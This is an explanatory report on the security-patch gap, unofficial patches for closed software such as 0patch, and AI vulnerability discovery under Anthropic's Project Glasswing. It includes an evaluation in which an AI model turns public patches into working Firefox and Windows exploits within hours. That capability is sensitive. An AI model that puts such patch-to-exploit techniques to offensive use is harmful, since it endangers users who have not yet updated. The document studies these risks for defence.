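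The estimate of a fourfold increase comes from that random search. Once Mozilla released an update, the quickest 80% of users took 3.4 days on average to install it, which adds up to 27 days of exposure over about eight updates. Adding the attacker's 82 days brings the total to 109 days, four times the original 27.

The estimate assumes that the attacker recognises a security repair when he reads one and can exploit the flaw the same day. This overstates what an attacker could do in 2011. If he needed a week to build each attack, he would lose up to 56 of his 82 days, and exposure would roughly double instead of quadrupling.

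Barth and colleagues concluded that disguising repairs was futile, and Ressler later told Chrome's developers the same. They advised projects to keep security patches in a private copy of the code, let trusted testers try them there, and publish them on the day of release. The drawback is less testing, because the many volunteers who run Firefox's nightly builds would no longer catch a faulty patch before it reached everyone else. A larger group of trusted testers would catch more mistakes but would also be easier for an attacker to join.

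Discussing a security repair in private can draw attention to it if the code is public. Linux developers debate ordinary changes on public mailing lists but prepare many security repairs in private. Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues (2020), in *The Sound of Silence*, therefore searched the public repository for changes that nobody had discussed on the lists. Among changes from the seven months before the release of Linux 5.4, they found 29 that had skipped the lists and repaired 12 vulnerabilities. These changes appeared in the repository between 2 and 179 days before the vulnerabilities were disclosed.

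For closed software, the patch gap starts only on release day, when attackers can compare the new binary with the old one, as researchers did with the Schannel patch. Comparing binaries is harder than reading a source patch, and by then users can install the update.

### From weeks to hours

This work used to take attackers considerable time. In 2017 the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws.

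*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites these cases for comparison with an AI model. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave recent security patches to the company's Claude Mythos Preview. The model first had to make the unpatched program crash, then build a working attack. For Firefox, it received the source code of each patch. For Windows, it had only the old and new binaries, a partial reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short public notice.

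| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working attacks | 8 | 8 |
| Time the patch was public before release | 19 days (median) | none |

The first Firefox attack took just under an hour. An attacker with the same model could have had it ready 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired version. The eight Windows attacks cost about $2,000 each. Lack of source code was not a major obstacle, although the Firefox and Windows flaws differed too much to compare their success rates.

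Anthropic was testing its own product, in conditions that made the task easier. The Firefox attacks worked against the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, without the full browser's protections. The Windows attacks only help someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also told the model which Firefox changes were security repairs and how severe the flaws were, so it did not need to do the search that Barth and colleagues had studied. But Barth and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can use the right change the same day he finds it is no longer far-fetched.

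Others report similar speeds. The security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn a patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into an attack in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a core maintainer of the programming language OCaml, saw suspicious requests to his website about ten minutes after developers had shared a repair for discussion. He inferred that automated programs were watching the repository, according to Willison (2026), but such requests are common on the web, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Madhavapeddy gave stronger evidence when he said that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, a statement Schneier (2026) quotes in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*.

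### More secrecy or less

One response is to release repairs sooner. Madhavapeddy argues for this, and Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Users still have to install the updates. Even Microsoft's managed update service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

Some maintainers want to end secrecy earlier, when a flaw has been reported but not repaired. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, wondered on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) whether to treat every flaw found with AI as one that others could easily find too. If so, hiding it would achieve little. In May Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers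 with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The same month, Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days while they prepared patches. Other people found and published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor was ready.

Private handling also takes work. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his projects' procedures were "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports. He also acknowledged an objection to his proposal: AI services are slow and expensive, so a flaw that one person found with AI isn't necessarily easy for the next person to find. He settled on advising colleagues to avoid secrecy unless it was necessary.

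A flaw in PHP, the open-source language behind a large share of websites, let attackers take control of a web server. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, researchers reported the flaw on 24 August 2026, and PHP's developers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released a patch on 21 October. The developers kept the patch private until its release, much as Barth and colleagues had advised, and gave website owners 18 hours' notice of the release.

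Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* recounts that somebody accidentally released a video of the attack, and other people used AI to work out the details more than 12 hours before the patch was due. A security company then published its own version of the repair six hours early. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports a claim by the head of the internet company Cloudflare that attempted attacks eventually rose from thousands to millions. The official patch didn't cover older versions of PHP.

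Immediate disclosure might still have been worse, because it would have left websites exposed for 58 days if PHP's developers had worked at the same pace. Publicity would probably have hurried them, since they took four weeks to acknowledge the report. But even if they had worked nearly two and a half times as fast, the speedup Arora and colleagues estimated, the exposure would have lasted more than three weeks instead of less than a day. Secrecy was better by this measure only if no attacker found the flaw during those 58 days, but two teams of researchers had found it independently.

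## Unofficial Windows patches: can only the producer repair closed software?

A security company could publish its own repair for PHP six hours before the official one because PHP's source code is public. Supporters of open source often argue that users of closed software never have this option. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Repairing a program requires its source code.
2. Only the producer of a closed program has the source code.
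3. Users of a closed program must therefore wait for the producer to repair it.

Hoepman and Jacobs conclude that only the producer can repair closed software. It is nearly true that only the producer has the source. Microsoft has shown Windows source code to some governments since 2003, but those governments can't release their own versions of Windows. But a repair doesn't require the source, since outsiders have written working patches for Windows from the binary alone since at least 2005. They have patched only a small share of its flaws, though, and users of open software often have to wait for somebody else to make a repair too.

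### The image-file flaw of December 2005

A Windows Metafile (WMF) image is a list of drawing commands that Windows carries out. One command, unrelated to drawing, let programs tell Windows which routine to run if the user cancelled a print job. Microsoft (2006) explained on its security blog that this command was older than the image format, and that its programmers had carried it over with all the others around 1990. An attacker could put his own routine into an image and use this command to make Windows run it when somebody viewed the image on a web page.

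Microsoft learned on 27 December 2005 that attackers were doing this and began work on a patch the next day, according to its *Vulnerability in Graphics Rendering Engine Could Allow Remote Code Execution*. By the morning of 31 December, the programmer Ilfak Guilfanov had published his own patch. Microsoft released its official patch five days later, on 5 January 2006.

Guilfanov didn't have the source code of Windows, but he was the main author of the disassembler IDA. His patch worked because a running program's instructions sit in the computer's memory, where other software can overwrite them. To block a single command, a patcher can replace the first few instructions of the function that handles it with a jump to new code. The new code refuses the dangerous command and passes any other command on to the original function. According to Hex-Rays' *Windows WMF Metafile Vulnerability HotFix*,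 Guilfanov's patch loaded itself into almost every running program and changed a function called Escape() so that it no longer accepted the print-cancelling command. He had to find the function the command passed through, but he didn't need to understand the rest of Windows.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *Technical document on WMF vulnerability and Guilfanov's patch available* observed that Microsoft's patch did the same thing as Guilfanov's, except that Microsoft could edit the source and recompile it. The official patch was somewhat more precise because it blocked the command only in images. Guilfanov's patch blocked any program from using the command through Escape(), and he warned that some programs might need it.

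Microsoft may have had a working repair as early as Guilfanov did. A researcher who had seen a leaked version of its patch told eWeek that Microsoft had made it immediately after the first attacks. On 3 January the company was still testing and translating the patch and planned to release it with its regular monthly updates on 10 January, according to a copy of its notice in Warp2Search's *Vulnerability in Graphics Rendering Engine Could Allow Remote Code Execution* (2005). Users were therefore waiting mainly for testing and release, as they were with the browser patches that Schoen timed. Giving outsiders the source code would have saved little of that time.

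Meanwhile, Microsoft advised users to switch off the Windows program that displayed these images, but acknowledged that this didn't protect them against images inside Word documents. Outside experts also pointed out that an attack could bypass the program and call the flawed library directly, according to Computerwoche.

Users who preferred Guilfanov's patch had to decide whether to trust him. In *Ilfak to the rescue!*, Mikko (2005) recommended the patch on the blog of the security company F-Secure because of Guilfanov's reputation, although the blog didn't normally cover unofficial patches. Guilfanov also published the patch's source code, so others could inspect the repair even though Windows itself was closed. The SANS Internet Storm Center reviewed the code and published an annotated copy. Distributing the patch was harder, as his website was down on 3 January. Laudanski (2006), in *Re*,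 announced that the security site CastleCops was hosting the downloads instead.

Some organisations wouldn't have installed the unofficial patch. Donna Pfeil, responsible for network security at a Chicago bank, was frustrated with Microsoft but told eWeek that she would be very wary of anything except a thoroughly vetted Microsoft patch. In the bulletin that accompanied the official patch, Microsoft (2006) noted that it tested its updates for compatibility and released them in 23 languages at once, and that it couldn't give similar assurance for other people's patches.

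### From volunteers to a business

Gadi Evron, a security researcher, recommended Guilfanov's patch in *WMF round-up, updates and de-mystification* (2006). Later that year the two men and other volunteers formed the Zeroday Emergency Response Team (ZERT) to write patches for flaws that attackers were already using. In September 2006 ZERT patched a flaw in the way Windows displayed graphics on web pages, four days before Microsoft did. The team patched only a few flaws before becoming inactive.

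The Slovenian service 0patch turned the same idea into a business. Its patches usually consist of a few processor instructions, which a program on the customer's computer applies in memory while Windows is running. The customer doesn't have to restart the computer and can remove one patch without losing the others.

The LegacyHive flaw, which a researcher published on 14 July 2026 without waiting for a repair, illustrates how 0patch works. Windows keeps each user's settings and stored secrets in files called registry hives. When somebody starts a program under another account, a Windows service loads that account's hives. The service first checked whether the user had full access to a hive. If the check failed, the service still loaded the hive, but with the operating system's far greater rights instead of the user's. An attacker could make the check fail on a decoy and then swap in an administrator's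 hive before the service loaded it.

0patch released a free patch on 20 July, six days after the flaw became public. Kolšek (2026) writes in *Free micropatches available for "LegacyHive" 0day* that the patched service always uses the user's own rights, and loads the file as read-only if the check fails. Microsoft released a patch on 11 August, 22 days after 0patch.

Kolšek, who runs 0patch, wrote his patch without the source code, so he had to guess why Microsoft had written such an odd check. He supposed that an earlier security repair had broken shared computers in places like schools, where users' settings are read-only, and that a programmer had then added an exception for them. In an open-source project he could have looked up the change and probably found an explanation, which would have made it easier to write a patch that didn't break a legitimate use.

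In *Long Live Windows 10... With 0patch* (2024), Kolšek claims that when 0patch repairs a publicly known flaw before Microsoft does, its patch comes out 49 days earlier on average. This figure comes from the seller and covers only flaws that 0patch chose and was able to repair. It also excludes flaws that Microsoft repaired first, so it can't show which of the two is usually faster.

Much of 0patch's business comes from old versions of Windows. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025 but gave consumers another year of security updates. Businesses can buy three more years for $427 per computer. 0patch charges €25 or €35 a year and promises at least five years of patches, according to *Welcome to your new family, Windows 10!* (Kolšek, 2025).

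For these old versions, 0patch can often start from Microsoft's own work. In April 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw its staff had found in the part of Windows that sets up encrypted network connections. 0patch explains in *Micropatches released for Windows Internet Key Exchange Service Extensions RCE (CVE-2026-33824)* that it used the official patch to work out how to trigger the flaw, then wrote a "logically identical" repair for ten older versions of Windows. 0patch brought the repair to people Microsoft no longer served, but Microsoft had found the flaw and designed the fix.

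### The limits of outside repair

0patch has repaired more than 220 vulnerabilities in total, according to its *Better security patches*. Microsoft repaired at least 398 on 11 August 2026 and more than 570 the month before, according to *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes* (Krebs, 2026). Those two monthly batches contain more than four times as many repairs as 0patch has ever made.

Kolšek's defence is that outsiders rarely know the details of most flaws that Microsoft repairs, and that attackers almost never exploit those flaws. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, gives this some support in Help Net Security's *Microsoft patches 400+ vulnerabilities, one zero-day under attack (CVE-2026-68820)* (2026), where he notes that the number of flaws exploited before a patch exists hasn't risen with the number repaired. But an unsupported version of Windows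 is still in danger after the official patch. If Windows 10 and Windows 11 share a flaw, an attacker can learn about it by taking apart the patch for Windows 11. Xiao and colleagues showed that AI can now turn such patches into attacks, so relying on a flaw's obscurity instead of repairing it is becoming less safe.

0patch says in *Dropping a 0day?* that it can repair programs that run on Windows, and parts of Windows that run as ordinary programs, but not the kernel, the core that controls the machine. The one flaw in Microsoft's August batch that attackers were already known to be using was in a kernel driver.

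A repair may also be too big to make in a few instructions. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, examined 131 vulnerabilities in five open-source programs and found that the average patch was 54 lines of source code in four functions. Of the 21 flaws for which they found detailed records, nine took the developers two to six attempts to repair.

Blocking flawed code is easier than correcting it, if users can do without what the code did. Huang and colleagues built a tool, also called Talos, that makes a program skip a vulnerable function and behave as if an ordinary error had occurred. They estimate that this would neutralise 75% of potential vulnerabilities and that users would lose little in 71% of those cases, or slightly more than half of all potential vulnerabilities. Their tool works from source code, so someone with only a binary would probably neutralise fewer. Guilfanov's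 patch was a block of this kind, and it was easy to accept because hardly anyone needed the function it disabled, which let images cancel print jobs.

Outside patches also need maintenance. Kolšek published the code of one in *One... Two... Three Micropatches For Three Windows 0days* (2019). It applied to one version of one Windows file, and at first 0patch offered it only for a single edition of Windows 10. 0patch reports that it has issued more than 3,000 patches for about 220 vulnerabilities, or about 14 for each. If Microsoft changes the file for some other reason, 0patch has to check its patch and perhaps rewrite it. Guilfanov avoided this work by telling users to remove his patch once the official one was available. 0patch can't do that for every flaw, because it also covers some that Microsoft has decided not to repair.

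Customers must trust 0patch a great deal, because its program runs on their computers with the highest privileges outside the kernel. A mistake or a break-in at 0patch could create a new danger. Microsoft's patches can fail too. In August 2026, the researcher who had published LegacyHive released an attack that appeared to get around Microsoft's July patch for a flaw in Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. An independent analyst confirmed that the attack worked.

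United States law allows some outside repair of closed software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted software, but the Library of Congress grants exceptions for three years at a time. The current exception for good-faith security research runs until October 2027. It allows people to test, investigate and correct flaws on devices they have lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner has given permission. It doesn't allow them to supply others with tools for bypassing locks, which would often be needed to install a repair on other people's phones or radios. This restriction matters less for Windows, because the computer's owner can usually change a running program without bypassing a lock. The exception also leaves licence terms and the rest of copyright law in place.

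In the European Union, where 0patch is based, the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors in it, within the terms of the contract. The ruling protects buyers who repair their own copies, but it is less clear how far it protects a company that sells repairs to others. 0patch accuses Microsoft of hinting at legal action against researchers, but that dispute is about publishing flaws. Its milder complaint about its own treatment is that someone at Microsoft once more or less demanded that it post a notice saying Microsoft didn't want people to use 0patch's patches.

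### Open code that users can't repair

Android phones are a common counterexample to the producer-only argument, which implies that users of open software should be able to avoid waiting for repairs. Android's core is open source, but manufacturers add closed components and control the updates. Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019), in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, studied flaws that Google listed in its monthly Android bulletins between August 2015 and January 2019. Repairs that Linux developers had already made took an average of 325 days to appear in a bulletin, and repairs from the chip manufacturer Qualcomm took 308. Phone manufacturers then had to adapt the repairs. These figures are old and don't include the time after a bulletin, so they can't show how long owners wait in 2026.

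Some phone owners never received a repair for Stagefright, a 2015 flaw that let attackers take over a phone with a video message and affected almost a billion devices. Google had a patch in August 2015, but Huang and colleagues later wrote that many phone models still lacked a usable one. The patch's source code was public, yet many phones accept only software signed by the manufacturer. Volunteers maintain LineageOS, a free version of Android, for some phones that manufacturers have abandoned, but owners can install it only if they can unlock the phone.

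An open-source project can leave a finished repair out of its releases even when no manufacturer blocks it. Developers normally make a repair in the main version of the code, where they do their new work. Someone then has to copy it into the versions that people use, which developers call backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, describes an automated search for repairs that projects had never copied into their latest release. He roughly estimates that he has found thousands, some of them for serious flaws in popular projects, but he did not measure how common such omissions are.

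Nisimi thinks the maintainers usually know they have repaired a vulnerability, since many of the changes refer to a security notice. They forget to copy the repair, or rely on an automatic process that doesn't work. In Parcel's case, the repair would have entered the public repository on 7 July but been missing from the version released on 21 July. An attacker could read about the flaw indefinitely while the hospital believed it had the latest protection. A user could apply the public repair immediately, which would be impossible with a closed program, but only if someone noticed that the release lacked it.

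A flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that many Java programs use to record events, affected many closed products that contained it. In November 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that attackers could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a short piece of text. The maintainers released a repaired version about two weeks later, then several more because the first repair was incomplete. An organisation could put the new version into programs it had written itself. For software it had bought, it first had to find out whether the product contained Log4j, then wait for the supplier to release an update.

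Like Guilfanov, some users found a way around the wait. They deleted the one file in Log4j that contained the dangerous feature, which they could do in a binary without source code, while others did nothing. More than four years later, Orca Security reported that 46% of the 1,079 organisations it surveyed in the United States and Europe were still exposed to the flaw, according to Williams (2026), in *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*. Orca sells tools that detect such problems, but even if the true share were half as large, the main obstacle by then would be installation, since the repair had been free to everyone since 2021.

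### Which kind of openness matters

Access to the source code helps in writing a repair, and is probably essential for large ones, but Guilfanov and 0patch wrote their patches without it. They did need computers on which they could install a modified program, which Windows allows but many phones that run mostly open code do not.

How much outsiders can repair depends on whether they may distribute changed versions of the software. 0patch sends its customers only its own instructions and leaves Microsoft's files unchanged, so it doesn't have to distribute copies of Windows. This works for small repairs, but 0patch can't offer anyone a complete, repaired Windows. Firebird's developers could distribute the whole database with any changes they wanted, so they could make larger repairs and build later ones on them.

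The argument that only the producer can repair closed software therefore depends more on the rights to change and redistribute a program than on the ability to read its source. Outsiders can sometimes repair closed software, but they can rarely maintain the repairs or distribute them widely. An open licence allows both, though outsiders still need enough people to do the work and devices that will accept the repairs. If Microsoft stops repairing an old version of Windows, 0patch can keep patching individual flaws, but nobody else can take over the program as Firebird's developers took over InterBase.

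## Project Glasswing: AI bug-finding in open-source and company code

In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in open-source software far faster than people could repair them. By 2 November Anthropic's Claude models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source code, according to the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. Public source code let Anthropic search these projects without asking anyone, and open licences let anyone repair them, but neither gave maintainers more time to deal with the results. Organisations with paid staff seem to have repaired their flaws faster, whether or not their code was public, though the available figures don't allow a comparison under equal conditions.

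### From candidates to patches

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic kept the model from the public because attackers could also have used it to find flaws. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. An outside security firm tries to reproduce each crash or suspected flaw the model finds, judges how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainers if it is real. One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that verify websites' identities, and so set up a convincing copy of a bank's site.

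Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the first detailed figures, as of 22 May. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated the severity of 6,202 as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, though they agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

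The November figures cover flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied the matching totals for May to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so the two months can be compared.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
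| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by 3,491, while the number of known patches grew by 532.

Many flaws never reached a maintainer. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 candidates, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a check. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic may have sent some directly. But it acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Because the code is public, anyone with a capable model can look for the same flaws in the meantime.

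### Why so few patches

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that it then allowed for a fix. It was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers don't always announce that a change fixes a vulnerability, and Anthropic has to use Claude to search for unannounced fixes. Maintainers also already had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

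The 90-day explanation has weakened since then, because the 90 days had passed by 20 August for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those 1,596 reports, about 970 of the reports would have gone more than five months without a known patch. Not all of the reports described real flaws, though. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without checking them first, and it later found many duplicates among its reports.

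Anthropic also wrote in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. This average can include only flaws already patched, about one in seven at the time. If maintainers patched the easy ones first, the average will rise as they finish the hard ones.

Patches that Anthropic doesn't know about are plausibly part of the explanation, but it is hard to say how large a part. They still protect users who install them, so any undercount makes maintainers look slower than they were.

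### Can outsiders check the figures?

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that hardly any of the flaws had been patched, that the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has an obvious reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it also sells the model and so benefits from figures that make it look capable.

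Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing even one letter of the document produces a different hash. Anthropic publishes a report's hash while the report is secret. Once it releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the same, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. This prevents Anthropic from rewriting a report unnoticed after the maintainers have responded. But until the details come out, outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the report describes a serious flaw, a trivial one or a mistake. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, less than a fifth of the candidates.

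In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), security researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. It isn't clear why this is so much lower than the dashboard's 629, but the ledger probably lags behind, since Garrity had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

He compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a "staggering failure". That comparison is unfair to the maintainers and to Anthropic, since maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't been told about, and no person has checked most of the candidates. He also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, but private reporting is also supposed to keep attackers from using them.

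Garrity's doubts about accuracy are more convincing. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the candidates that outside firms reviewed were real. But it counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the affected code. A high rate therefore doesn't guarantee that most reports are worth a maintainer's time. The ledger marks more than 1,600 entries as duplicates and another 419 as withdrawn.

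### Companies and Firefox

While open-source maintainers patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported, companies used Anthropic's Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 in the tool's first three weeks. Claude Security lets businesses scan their own code and generate proposed repairs, and the companies ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

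That explanation is reasonable, but the two figures aren't enough to test it. They come from different models, and Anthropic didn't say how many companies took part, how many flaws the tool found, or how severe they were. If the tool found 3,000 flaws, companies repaired most of them in three weeks, but if it found 100,000, they did worse than the volunteers. Companies can also run the tool when their programmers are free, while volunteers can't control when a report arrives. And a company that patches a program used only on its own servers doesn't have to release the repair to anyone.

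Firefox provides a better contrast because it is also open source. Anthropic reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Mozilla's developers work on public code, as the volunteers do, but Mozilla pays many of them. They also ran the search themselves, so no outsider had to convince them that a report was genuine, and the people who saw the results could write the fixes.

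This suggests that staff and control over the search matter more than whether the code is public. But this is only one project, and the 271 flaws are those that Mozilla fixed. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how many others Mozilla's developers rejected or postponed.

Closed-source producers report their successes in much the same way. Microsoft's AI scanner, MDASH, found 16 Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical, that Microsoft patched in April and May 2026, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. Microsoft didn't disclose how many candidates the scanner produced or how many were false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate a repair rate for Microsoft as they roughly can for the open-source projects.

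### Searching without permission

Anyone can download open-source code and have an AI model look for flaws in it. For closed software, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers only products that the company is authorised to study. Openness therefore helped greatly in finding flaws. One company could search over a thousand projects within months, including many that could never have paid for such a search.

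It is less clear how much longer keeping source code secret will be a technical obstacle to this kind of search. A model can run a binary through a decompiler, which reconstructs rough source code, then work out what each part does and look for mistakes as it would in ordinary source. Some of the mistakes it finds will be errors in the reconstruction, which it can rule out by testing each suspected flaw on the original program.

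Xiao and colleagues' Windows experiment shows that much of this already works, but their model was studying flaws that Microsoft had just patched, so it could compare the old and new binaries to see where to look. Someone hunting for an unknown flaw has to search the whole program. Anthropic's dashboard covers only open-source software, so it doesn't measure how much slower that search is without the source code.

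AI models learn partly from public code. If they find flaws more easily in programs they have seen before, this might give open source another advantage or disadvantage. Microsoft tested the MDASH scanner on a driver it had never published and in which it had planted 21 flaws. MDASH found all 21 with no false alarms. Familiarity with the code evidently isn't essential, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

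If reconstructing source code becomes easy and reliable, Anderson's λ will approach 1 and withholding the source will hardly slow anyone down. Honest outsiders might still search less because they respect licence terms or follow policies like Anthropic's, which attackers ignore. Meijer and colleagues similarly complained that TETRA's secrecy hindered scientists more than spies.

### The load on maintainers

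OpenSSL had one full-time developer when Heartbleed was disclosed. It used to receive about nine vulnerability reports a month and now receives as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In one year, its developers read just over 400 reports and published 43 vulnerabilities as a result, or about one for every nine reports.

A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick estimates that reading and understanding a report takes half an hour to an hour. At that rate, 70 reports a month would take 35 to 70 hours, not counting the time to write fixes. OpenSSL now has paid developers who can do this work, but many projects don't. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 vulnerabilities published worldwide by 29 October 2026, 125% more than by the same date in 2025, and notes that the people who handle reports to open-source projects are mostly unpaid.

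Checking reports that turn out to be wrong also takes time. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports. They said the money attracted badly researched and sometimes invented reports, many of them written with AI. Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities on 1 October and will review it in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Such programmes made sense when too few people were looking for flaws. When a report takes almost no effort to produce, rewards can attract so many worthless reports that the useful ones are hard to find, though withdrawing rewards may also drive away some skilled researchers.

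Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called early AI bug reports "appalling", but said that Anthropic's, including raw output from the model, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working attack attached, because an engineer can verify them immediately. His comments appear in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), which describes OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October.

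OSS Scanner sends the model's findings to maintainers who sign up, with a proposed repair when one is available, without anyone at Anthropic checking them first. Maintainers do the checking instead of outside firms, which removes the queue at those firms but gives maintainers more work. Anthropic therefore recommends the service only to teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The unchecked reports have no 90-day deadline, which is easier on volunteers but removes some of the pressure that Arora and colleagues found speeds up repairs.

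Accounts differ on how much checking the scanner's findings still need. Professional testers examined 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report and 11 real but duplicates, and rejected one. Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl. But of the first 34, he found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity, with the other nine undecided, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

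These results needn't contradict each other. The testers saw only findings with high ratings, across 48 projects, while Stenberg was judging reports on one program he knows extremely well. A maintainer may also reject a real mistake in the code because no attacker could reach it. Still, Stenberg decides what happens to curl, and by his count three quarters of the reports he had ruled on needed no security fix.

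Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. By November its dashboard counted 3,225 such reports, because Anthropic had stopped counting those that repeated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn. Maintainers may already have spent time on the reports it removed from the count.

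### Sending a repair with the report

Maintainers would have less work if someone else checked each flaw and worked out a fix before reporting it to them. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft tried this on six projects, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

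A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out a specific repair for each, which took about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had repaired 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the repairs, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

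Counting only released patches, the pilot's repair rate is 14 out of 99, or 14%, close to Glasswing's 12%. The pilot's 56% rate also counts repairs that had not been released, whereas Anthropic describes Glasswing's 629 patches as ones that maintainers have released. The pilot may have sped up the writing of repairs considerably without yet having much effect on what users could install. Its six projects, which include ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, were also unusually well placed to respond, since all came from a list of projects that GitHub funds.

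The method depends on experts, who are scarce. If checking each project takes an expert two days, the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard would take one person 1,360 working days, or roughly six years. Microsoft or Anthropic can afford that, although new code would need checking again.

AI can also write repairs. In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its tool CodeMender had contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one before submission. GitHub sells a similar tool called Agentic Autofix, which writes a repair, rescans the code for the flaw, and runs the project's tests to check whether anything else has broken. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira claims that an earlier version, which only suggested repairs, helped customers clear old security warnings four times as fast as people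 working alone.

These checks can miss a lot, because a second scan looks only for the kinds of flaw the scanner can detect, and tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Human programmers also get repairs wrong, as the developers in Huang and colleagues' sample often did. TechRadar refers to unnamed earlier reports that most AI-suggested repairs caused more problems than they solved, but the tools have changed quickly.

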